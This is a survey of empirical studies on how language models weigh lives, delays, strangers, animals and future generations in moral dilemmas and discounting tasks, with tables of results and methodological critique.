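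Every model gave more rule-based reasons when the groups were the same size and more outcome-based reasons when the sizes differed. The contrast was stronger in more capable models. Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but a single consistent view could produce the same pattern. Someone who always saves the larger group and treats everyone equally when the groups are the same size would mention numbers only when the sizes differ.

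The labels also don't always match the verdicts. Models that often appealed to equality, which is labeled a rule-based reason, tended to save the larger group more often. This makes sense if equality means each person counts the same, because five people then count for more than one. Taurek, by contrast, took equality to mean an equal chance of rescue.

When the groups differed in size, Samway and colleagues scored each model from 0 (it always saved the single person) to 1 (it always saved the larger group). Choosing at random would score about 0.5. Models averaged 0.64 when they decided first and explained afterwards, and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Reasoning first led models to save more people, even though they gave relatively more rule-based reasons than when they decided first.

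Models trained to reason usually scored higher still than similar ordinary models that a prompt told to think step by step.

| Ordinary model | Score | Similar reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.77 | QwQ 32B | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.94 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 |
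| Qwen 3 32B | 0.95 | Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on | 1.00 |

In Raiyan's donation experiments, step-by-step reasoning favoured the single child, but the models never saw the two numbers together. In the car dilemma they see both, so a model that reasons about them is very unlikely to miss that five is more than one.

Preference training also moved models towards saving the larger group. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The scores rose, for example from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B and from 0.50 to 0.62 for the much smaller Instella 3B. The training data may therefore have contained a preference for saving more people, although nobody has checked this directly.

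The score combines dilemmas that set one person against two with dilemmas that set one against five. A model could reach 0.79 by responding to the size of the difference, or by favouring the larger group equally often in both cases but sometimes choosing by age or social status instead.

### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

A model may refuse to pull the lever in the ordinary trolley dilemma for at least three reasons: it gives little weight to the additional lives, it follows a rule against killing, or it tends to do nothing. The dilemma can't distinguish these explanations, because following the rule and doing nothing lead to the same answer.

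The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model to tell them apart. Each story comes in four versions. A moral norm forbids the action in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, the benefits of acting are greater than the costs in one version and smaller in the other.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the chooser does whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the chooser follows the norm. If neither happens, the chooser does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. When a norm forbids an action whose benefits outweigh its costs, the probability of acting is therefore

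C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

When the costs outweigh the benefits, the initial C disappears and the rest stays the same. C is therefore the amount by which the probability of acting is higher when the benefits outweigh the costs. This also holds when the norm requires the action.

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) gave three models 12 realistic stories, each in all four versions. The table shows how often each model accepted the action when told that nobody was observing its decision.

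| Model | Forbidden, benefits greater | Forbidden, costs greater | Required, benefits greater | Required, costs greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% |

The estimates of C are 0 for Qwen, 0.05 for Llama and 0 for DeepSeek. The estimates of N are higher, at 0.50, 0.61 and 0.21. Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence all three models much more than consequences do.

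When a norm required an action, Qwen and DeepSeek both accepted it slightly more often if its costs outweighed its benefits. C is a probability and can't be negative, so this reversal shows up as zero, the same value as no sensitivity.

There is too little data to give the reversal much weight. Wu and Deng asked every question ten times at a temperature of zero, but the repeated answers were probably identical, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one twelfth. If so, each percentage is based on 12 stories, and the gap between 42% and 58% is a difference of two stories. The published confidence intervals don't help much either, since the one for Qwen's N runs from 0.87 to 1.13 and doesn't include the estimate of 0.50.

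The estimates of I differ much more clearly, at 1.00 for Qwen, 0.82 for Llama and 0.21 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 accepted most actions even when a norm forbade them and the harm outweighed the benefit. If it chooses to pull a lever to save five people, the reason could be its general tendency to act rather than the number of lives saved. Likewise, Qwen might refuse to push someone off a footbridge because it rarely chooses to act.

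### Adding a consequence to a dilemma

Wu and Deng's stories switch between good and bad consequences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, published by Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer in March 2026, makes a smaller change. Sauter and Schirmer started with 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". For most of these, they used GPT-4o to write up to three new versions. One states a good consequence of breaking the rule, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and a third puts someone close to the chooser in danger.

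In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The new consequence is that killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to keep the number of people and the main outcomes fixed, so that the added words would only make the existing benefits more explicit. But further crimes have further victims, so the sentence also adds an unknown number of future victims. If a model becomes more willing to kill the leader, it might be counting these victims as well as the hostages.

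The study tested 22 models on dilemmas in their original form and with an added consequence (269 dilemmas), vivid suffering (138) or a close relationship (178). Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the two actions. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually preferred to follow the rule, and newer models from most companies followed it more strictly than older ones. With the added details, nearly all models broke the rule more often, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

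Models that rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted their verdicts about as far as models that often broke it. How closely a model follows a rule thus seems largely separate from how much it responds to consequences, as the CNI model assumes.

To compare models with people, Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 volunteers about 20 of the dilemmas. Like the models, each volunteer saw only one version of each dilemma. The table shows the average increase in rule-breaking, in percentage points. The figures for models come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three new versions.

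| | Stated consequence | Vivid suffering | Close relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

People responded most to close relationships, while models responded most to stated consequences. The human ranking is uncertain, though, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily, from 4 to 13 points for consequences and from 5 to 19 for relationships. The volunteers were also mostly young Europeans and were told to answer by intuition, which may have reduced the effect of consequences. The evidence is clearer that models were less sensitive to relationships than people were.

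Models and people also tended to shift on different dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer correlated each model's shifts across the 20 dilemmas with the human shifts. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation needs to be about 0.45 to stand out from chance, and only three of the 22 models reached that for added consequences. The correlation was 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and −0.12 for GPT-4.1. Some of this mismatch must be noise in the human data, because only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma.

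The largest disagreement involved banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the prompt added that a ban would prevent harm, people became moderately more willing to impose it, while some models went from never banning the user to always doing so. Some GPT-4 and Claude models also reversed completely when the prompt mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. Sauter and Schirmer describe the larger closed models as "hyper-utilitarian" in such cases.

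However, the human figure is an average over many people, while the model's figure comes from asking the same model repeatedly. Suppose every volunteer would ban the user once the harm seemed serious enough, but their thresholds differed. The added sentence would then change some people's minds and not others', and the average would move moderately. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has only one threshold. If the sentence takes it over that threshold, its ban rate jumps from 0 to 100%, even if it weighs harm exactly as a typical person does. The reversal could still do harm, because one model may answer the same question for millions of users, who would all get the new verdict.

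In other cases, added detail changed people's verdicts much more than models'. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three kinds of detail shifted people's verdicts a lot but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training models to follow instructions has taught them to treat an explicit order as binding. Emphasising agony in dilemmas about assisted death also had little effect on most models' verdicts.

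The main results come from models with extended reasoning turned off. Turning it on changed little for GPT-5.1, whose shift for added consequences went from 5.3 to 6.2 points. The shift for the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

Sauter and Schirmer also adjusted these shifts directly in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded how the model's internal activity changed between an original dilemma and its new version, and averaged it over many dilemmas. When they subtracted this average change from the model's activity as it answered, the shift disappeared, and when they added it, the shift grew. This lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

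### Counts that stop at five

The biggest weakness of this research for studying scale is its small numbers. None of the experiments weighs five lives against five hundred or five million. Jin and colleagues and Samway and colleagues used groups of one to five, as the Moral Machine did, and the trolley votes compare five lives with one and with four. The text and image experiment described earlier went somewhat further, to ten lives saved for each life lost. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) includes a model-written trolley scenario that happens to put 100 people on the track, but does not compare it with the same scenario at a smaller number.

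Larger numbers matter because many people who accept a rule against killing also think that it no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. The table shows how three choosers would respond to the footbridge dilemma if killing one person saved different numbers of people.

| People saved | Counts lives only | Rule with a threshold of 1,000 | Absolute rule |
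|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Push | Refuse | Refuse |
| 500 | Push | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5,000 | Push | Push | Refuse |
| 5 million | Push | Push | Refuse |

When only five lives are at stake, a model that would harm someone only to save a much larger number gives the same answer as a model that would never do so. The six models that refused to push could be of either kind, and the two kinds would behave very differently in a disaster that threatened a city.

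Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a model responds to the difference between two numbers or to their ratio. Killing one person to save two and killing 100 to save 101 both save one additional life. A chooser who values every life equally would see the same net gain in both cases, while one who values lives on a logarithmic scale would see almost no gain in the second. With groups of up to five, the closest available comparison is between killing one to save two and killing four to save five, where the ratio of people saved to people killed falls only from 2 to 1.25.

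Adding more people to the lever dilemma probably wouldn't change the verdicts, because every model that Ding and colleagues tested already chose to pull the lever for a net gain of one life. The footbridge dilemma would be a better test, because six models refused to push. Asking those six again with 50, 5,000 and 5 million people on the track would show whether any of these numbers changes their answer.

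## Delayed rewards and deadlines

Most experiments on how language models weigh time are about money for a single recipient. A typical prompt offers a small sum today or a larger one in a few weeks to the model itself, a character it plays or the user it is advising. These choices bear on moral verdicts only indirectly. Someone might take $50 today over $60 next month because the rent is due, which tells us little about how they would compare a life saved now with two lives saved in thirty years.

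### From choices to a discount rate

Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula to describe how a reward loses value with delay:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In the formula V = A / (1 + kD), A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is the sum today that the chooser treats as equally good. The discount rate k sets how fast the value falls, and the reward loses half its value after 1/k days. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a k of 0.013 for people and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude. A reward a year away therefore keeps about 17% of its value at the human rate and about 63% at the models' rate.

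The human rate comes from a questionnaire that Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published in 1999 to compare heroin users with non-users. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller reward today or a larger one later, and has a break-even value of k at which the two are worth the same. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, that value is about 0.00016, so only a very patient person waits. For $11 today or $30 in a week, it is about 0.25, so only a very impatient person takes the $11. A respondent's k is the value consistent with the most answers.

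The delays in the questionnaire run from a week to about six months, and the formula gives strange results when extended to generations or applied to lives. At a k of 0.013, one life saved today would be worth about 120 lives saved in 25 years. The median respondent in the survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney put the figure at six. Since people's rate for money differs so much from their rate for lives, a model's rate for money is a poor guide to how it would weigh future generations.

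### From impatient models to patient ones

Early studies found models less patient than people, but recent ones have mostly found the opposite. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than people. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward regardless of size, and the size of the rewards affected its choices only when both came at the same time. The discount rates estimated from GPT's choices were between about 170% and 220% a year, notably higher than the human rates used for comparison. GPT's rates were somewhat lower when the prompts were in languages that mark the future tense less strictly.

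Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. For each delay, they looked for the sum at which a model switched to taking the money now. Six of the nine models failed a basic competence test. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, for example, sometimes chose to receive nothing now rather than some money later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted delayed money more steeply than people had in a similar 1991 experiment. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models were repeating answers from published studies in their training data.

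In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months, and calculated how large a delayed sum had to be to match the immediate one. They then fitted a hyperbolic and an exponential discount curve to the results. On an exponential curve, value falls by the same percentage every year. GPT-4o's answers followed the hyperbolic curve closely. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse, although the main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

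Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". A hyperbolic shape does not show this by itself, because the weight also depends on k, which sets how steeply the curve falls at first. A hyperbola falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential curve with the same initial slope, but by then little value may remain. With k at 0.013, a reward five years away keeps 4% of its value, compared with 78% on an exponential curve that falls at 5% a year. The hyperbola stays below that exponential curve for about 130 years, and the experiment tested delays of only up to five years.

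Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked at which one they would first choose to wait. Some prompts also told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when told to be future-oriented and earlier ones when told to be present-oriented. They also leaned towards later rewards when playing a finance minister and towards earlier ones when imagining a national disaster.

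None of the other ten models shifted nearly as much. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and GPT-4o discounted more steeply even when told to be future-oriented. The two reasoning models may have interpreted the instructions better, which would not mean that they give more weight to the future. The stakes were also tiny, since the reward for waiting four weeks could be a single cent.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the bonus for waiting, with later rewards of roughly $25 to $85. A model with a stable discount rate should wait less often as the delay grows and more often as the bonus grows. Most of the models tested, including several reasoning models, showed no orderly response to the delay and the bonus.

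In June, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the 1999 questionnaire and reported that models' discount rates (k) were three to eight times lower than people's. The threefold difference matches Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0041 when it played a heroin user. In its ordinary role, that model had a k of 0.0025, so without the heroin role the models' rates were five to eight times lower than people's. Even the ordinary role might encourage patience, because the prompt told the Qwen models that they were 35-year-olds with stable jobs and average finances.

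In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the same questionnaire to seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model answered it 30 times in each of five conditions. Without added pressure, the models' median rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006, all below the human figure of 0.013.

### Why the results reversed

Part of the reversal comes from which human figures researchers chose for comparison. The table shows several of the rates as the share of a reward's value left after a delay.

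| Who was choosing | Discount rate | Value left after 90 days | Value left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 1999 study | k = 0.013 | 46% | 17% |
| GPT in 2023 | 172–221% a year | 75–78% | 31–37% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude in 2026 | k = 0.0016 | 87% | 63% |
| Seven models tested by Ozer and Nti | k = 0.0003–0.006 | 65–97% | 31–90% |

In 2023, GPT was already more patient than people by the 1999 standard. It looked impatient because *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* compared it with much lower human discount rates. People also discount small sums more steeply than large ones. The rewards in the questionnaire are all under $100, while Ross and colleagues used $1,000, so people are likely to be more patient in their study. A model's discount rate could therefore stay the same while its patience relative to people changed.

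Newer models may also be more patient about money, but none of these studies tested 2023 and 2026 models on the same task. A capable model might answer the questionnaire by comparing interest rates. Waiting 117 days for $55 instead of taking $54 now earns about 6% a year, and most of the other questions offer far higher returns than any savings account. A model that only compared interest rates would wait almost every time and have a k well under 0.001, so a low k can come from financial competence without any particular concern for the future.

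The questionnaire's questions also appear in many psychology papers, so a model might recognise a test of self-control and give the answers that look self-controlled. Ozer and Nti multiplied the sums by 1.3 in half of their runs to guard against memorised answers. This makes recall of particular answers less likely, but models could still have recognised the format.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found much less patience when they changed the standard amounts. They kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where a model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018. By this measure it looked slightly less patient than people, although it had looked five times more patient than them on the standard questionnaire.

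The result for Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret. Its median k was even higher, at 0.057, but it had a switching point on only eight questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme impatience. But the model's k of 0.0016 on the standard questionnaire shows that it mostly chose to wait there, so some switching points may be missing because it kept choosing to wait even when the bonus had almost disappeared.

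Reasoning before answering did not make Qwen3-4B more consistent. Its switching points fell from 26 to 10, and in one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving immediate access to the money as its reason. When the model played a heroin user, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later reward was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 when the later reward was $924 and waited when it was $925.

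The conversation around the questions can also change the result. Ozer and Nti told models to imagine they were under pressure. This raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold after a first round of answers. The larger increase would take a model's k from 0.0016 to about 0.020, above the human figure. Ozer and Nti suggest that models interpret a repeated question as a request for a different answer. In their pilot, Qwen first chose the delayed reward on all 27 questions, explaining that an AI doesn't need money immediately or mind when it arrives. After the pressure message, it switched to the immediate reward on 21 of them.

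In new conversations, however, the pressure wording had no effect on GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. A milder prompt, which described repeated failure and criticism without mentioning pressure, had a small effect that disappeared once Ozer and Nti removed runs in which a model answered every question with the same letter.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) had Qwen3-32B advise a user who could take one sum now or a larger one after a delay of between an hour and ten years. On average, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. This ratio falls between those the hyperbolic formula gives for the smaller Qwen3-8B's answers to the questionnaire and for people. Averaged over the same delays, the formula gives about 1.6 for Qwen3-8B (k = 0.0016) and about 3.5 for people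 (k = 0.013).

How patient a model is compared with people therefore depends on the human sample, the sums of money, the role the model plays and the previous message. Across the recent studies, though, current models usually wait when given the standard questionnaire without added pressure.

### Choosing an option that pays too late

A result that arrives after a deadline does not count, however patient the chooser is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 investment prompts each to test whether the models take this into account.

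Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in 10 years, either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. Some prompts set no time horizon. The rest required choosing the option with the greatest benefit for a stated horizon of one, three or six months, or one, two, five, 10, 20 or 50 years. The prompts also varied in the order and labels of the options and in their framing, such as whether an individual or a committee made the decision.

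With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. A model's coherence score is the share of these prompts on which it chooses the $20,000. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored at or close to 100%. Most open models with about four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

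| Time horizon in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

With a five-year horizon, Qwen3-4B chose money that would arrive in ten years, five years too late, 92% of the time. It chose the ten-year option more often as the horizon grew, so it may have matched longer horizons with later rewards without accounting for whether the money would arrive in time. Someone who saw only these answers might wrongly conclude that the model was being patient.

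Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that always answers without extended reasoning, failed differently, by nearly always choosing whichever option came first. Its figures of around 50% reflect this position bias rather than uncertainty. When the order changed, it gave the same answer at most 6% of the time at these three horizons. The size of the later reward made almost no difference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a simple rule, choosing the short-term option whenever the horizon is under ten years, without working out which rewards can arrive in time. They cite the sudden switch at ten years, but correct reasoning would produce the same switch because the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years. Varying the payout dates would distinguish the two explanations. If a prompt offered a large sum in four years and set a five-year horizon, a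 model following the simple rule would wrongly choose the short-term option.

The order of the options had a large effect on some strong models as well. When the prompt set no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time if it came second and 17% if it came first, so its overall rate of 55% is almost no evidence of its time preference. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year option most of the time in either order, with overall rates of 94% and 88%. GPT-5.4 also responded to the size of the reward. It chose the ten-year option 62.5% of the time when the reward was $100,000 and every time for the two larger sums.

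Mistakes about deadlines could also affect moral verdicts. Suppose a relief fund has to show results within five years, and a model recommends an irrigation channel that won't open for ten. The recommendation might look like concern for future generations when the model had only failed to account for the deadline. The test used investments, so we don't know how often models would make this mistake when lives are at stake.

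### Steering time preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its choice between sooner and later rewards. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copied one component's activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. This and other methods pointed mainly to layers 17 to 35, roughly the second half of the network. In these layers, the activity for horizons from seconds to centuries formed an ordered pattern. At the markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, the pattern became a clear split between the two options.

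To steer the model, the researchers calculated the average difference in its activity between long-term and short-term answers, then added a multiple of that difference to its activity as it processed new prompts. At the best setting, this made long-term answers about 3.4 times more likely relative to short-term ones, averaged per token (a word or part of a word). Steering also changed open-ended advice. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model emphasised resilience when steered one way and immediate communication and deadlines when steered the other. Stronger steering made its text incoherent.

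Mráz and Shenk, one of whom also worked on the first study, applied a similar method to Qwen3-32B. They derived the steering direction from answers to general questions, such as whether a project should focus on the next 30 days or the next ten years, and tested it on offers of money. At the strongest settings in one layer, the model steered towards the short term recommended waiting only if the later sum was at least 8.3 times the immediate one. Steering towards the long term reduced this ratio to 1.1. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects, in no consistent direction.

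This is good evidence that something inside these models affects both general planning and choices about money, but it may not be time preference alone. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and strategic than short-term ones, which are more urgent and practical, so the method may steer this broader style. The region in the smaller model also carries information about whether a chain of reasoning contains errors. The strongest changes in the larger model were more than a third the size of its normal activity, so they may have affected other abilities too.

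Both studies steered Qwen models with extended reasoning turned off, and their tests involved money, plans and general advice, not lives. Steering is unlikely to fix the mistakes about deadlines, because pushing a model towards the long term would make the ten-year option more attractive even when the money arrives too late.

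## Questionnaires on strangers, animals and future people

The experiments so far mostly vary how many people a decision affects or how long a benefit takes to arrive. Researchers also use questionnaires to ask models more directly whose welfare counts. They show a model a general statement, such as that people should care about everyone on the planet equally, and ask how much it agrees. The statements cover distant strangers, animals and, less often, people not yet born.

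### Equal concern and acceptable harm

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone counted equally. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, measures two parts of this view separately. The first, impartial beneficence, is the belief that people should promote everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers, even if it requires great personal sacrifice. The second, instrumental harm, is the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good.

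Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The five statements on beneficence cover sacrificing a leg to save a life, donating a kidney, giving away money one doesn't need, caring about all human beings equally, and whether failing to help is as wrong as doing harm. The four on harm cover hurting an innocent person to help several others, temporary political oppression, torture to stop a bomb, and the deaths of innocent people as collateral damage.

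Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models. They used six answer formats, some with the scale reversed, because they had found that the format affected the ratings. Each model reasoned about a statement before rating it and answered ten times in each format. A dash in the table means a model's answers varied too much for an average to be informative.

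| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | – |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
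| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Falcon 40B | – | – |

The human averages come from 282 people, most of whom had attended college. A later study of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries found similar averages of 3.88 and 3.38.

Ten models scored significantly higher than people on beneficence, and nine scored significantly lower on harm. Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm, but "strongly" fits the harm results better. Only six models averaged above 5 on beneficence, and another five averaged between neutral and slight agreement. The models' beneficence scores look high partly because the average person slightly disagreed with the statements.

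Marraffini and colleagues also compared the models with professional philosophers who hold different moral theories, and found that most models matched none of them. They call the models' pattern an "artificial morality". The pattern is still coherent, because someone could believe both in a demanding duty to help strangers and in a strict rule against harming anyone.

Refusals may have lowered some scores. Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-3.5 convert each answer into a number, with 0 for a refusal, and report averages over all 540 answers per model. If those averages include the zeros, a model that often declined to discuss torture would appear to disagree with it more strongly than it did.

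The beneficence average also combines several beliefs. Only one of the five statements is directly about whether distance should matter, while three are about how much a person has to give up. Claude 3 Opus could have scored low by rejecting the claim that anyone must sacrifice a leg, even if it agreed that strangers count as much as friends. None of the nine statements mentions future people, and none comes in versions with different numbers of people.

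To check that the results didn't depend on nine particular statements, Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 110 more and worked with three experts on utilitarianism to cut them to 90. All nine models that rated the new statements averaged within one point of their original scores.

### Larger and newer models

In all four model families where both sizes gave consistent answers (Llama 3, Yi, Mistral and Claude 3), the larger model scored lower on beneficence. This usually brought it closer to the human average, but Claude 3 Opus scored about half a point below that average, while Llama 3 70B was above it by a smaller margin.

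Small models may also agree too readily with any statement. Agreement always counts as the more utilitarian answer on this scale, so this would raise both scores. It can't fully explain the results, because Gemma 1.1 7B had the highest beneficence score but clearly rejected harm. *MAEBE* (2025) reuses the benchmark with reversed versions of the statements, which makes it easier to separate a habit of agreeing from a moral view.

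Other tests give conflicting results on whether larger models answer more like people. Takemoto found that larger models' answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars were closer to people's, and suggests that these models may be converging on a shared moral profile or may just be more consistent. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with Americans on 116 short moral scenarios and found that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers.

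All 15 models in the benchmark are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Somewhat newer models still differ greatly on whether to harm someone directly for a greater good. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models on dilemmas of this kind. The reasoning model QwQ endorsed the harmful act most readily and GPT-4.1 least.

### One human or a hundred dogs

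One study of animals comes closer to measuring scale, because it varies the numbers. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already used with adults and children. Two boats are sinking, and the respondent can save only one. In the main cases, one boat carries a human and the other carries 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Respondents can also answer that they can't decide.

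The scoring weights each dilemma by log₂(2x), where x is the number of passengers on the fuller boat, so dilemmas with more passengers count more. The four main cases have weights of 1, 2, 4.3 and 7.6. Their unrounded sum, 14.97, is the score for always saving the human. A score of 0 means no bias towards either side.

| | Humans over dogs | Humans over pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick | 14.97 | 14.97 |
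| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.46 | 14.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.35 | 14.97 |
| Qwen3 | 13.41 | 14.31 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 |
| Children aged 5 to 9 | 0.24 | 4.58 |

Four models chose to save the human every time, even over 100 animals. Qwen3 was the least consistent, but it still chose one human over 100 dogs at least about 80% of the time, assuming an undecided answer scores zero.

These results give only a lower limit on the exchange rate, because a model that would switch at 1,000 dogs gets the same score as one that would never switch. The models seemed to favor humans much less in the paired choices described earlier, where saving 60 giraffes had a higher utility than saving one human. Giraffes are rarer than dogs, and those prompts didn't state that the human would drown, so the two results may not conflict.

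Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that choosing the human isn't necessarily speciesist, meaning biased in favour of a species as such, because a human may have a longer life ahead or a family to support. They also gave the models six dilemmas in which two patients have the same fatal disease and there is medicine for only one. The patients were a human and a chimpanzee, two humans, or two chimpanzees. The researchers described each patient as having high or low cognitive capacity and held the capacity to suffer constant.

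When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven models answered 4 every time, the midpoint of a seven-point scale on which 1 meant definitely saving the human. People favoured the human, with averages of about 2. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models favoured the chimpanzee, but people still favoured the human.

The models therefore seem to give more weight to cognitive capacity than to species. This increases their concern for some animals, but it also means less concern for some people. Nearly all the models preferred to save a more capable human over a less capable one, a preference that was weak in people. But the prompts mentioned little besides species and capacity, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that models might give similar weight to an irrelevant trait if the description emphasised it.

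The same seven models expressed less bias in favour of humans than people do when they rated six general statements, such as that humans may use animals however they want. The models averaged between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism, and the human average was 3.6. A model can reject unlimited use of animals and still save one human over 100 dogs without contradicting itself, because the statement doesn't mention numbers or an emergency.

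The models also often identified speciesism without condemning it. In another part of the study, 17 models classified 1,003 statements about using animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, they labelled 86% speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They labelled statements about fur wrong more often (49%) than statements about meat (28%), much as people in Western countries object more to fur than to meat.

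### Charities for the present and the future

There is much less evidence about future people. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that longtermists increasingly emphasise risks, such as human extinction, that could prevent future generations from being born.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4.1 prioritises future generations, as part of a study of how fictional characters influence a model. It used 16 open questions about moral priorities and 24 choices between two fictional charities, one focused on future generations and one on people alive today. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 25.2% of the open questions and had a 16.3% probability of choosing the future-focused charity.

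The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character defends either future generations or people alive today, and an object such as a sweatshirt links that character to a university. In one set, characters from elite universities always defended future generations and those from less prestigious universities defended people alive today. A second set reversed the roles, and a third assigned universities at random.

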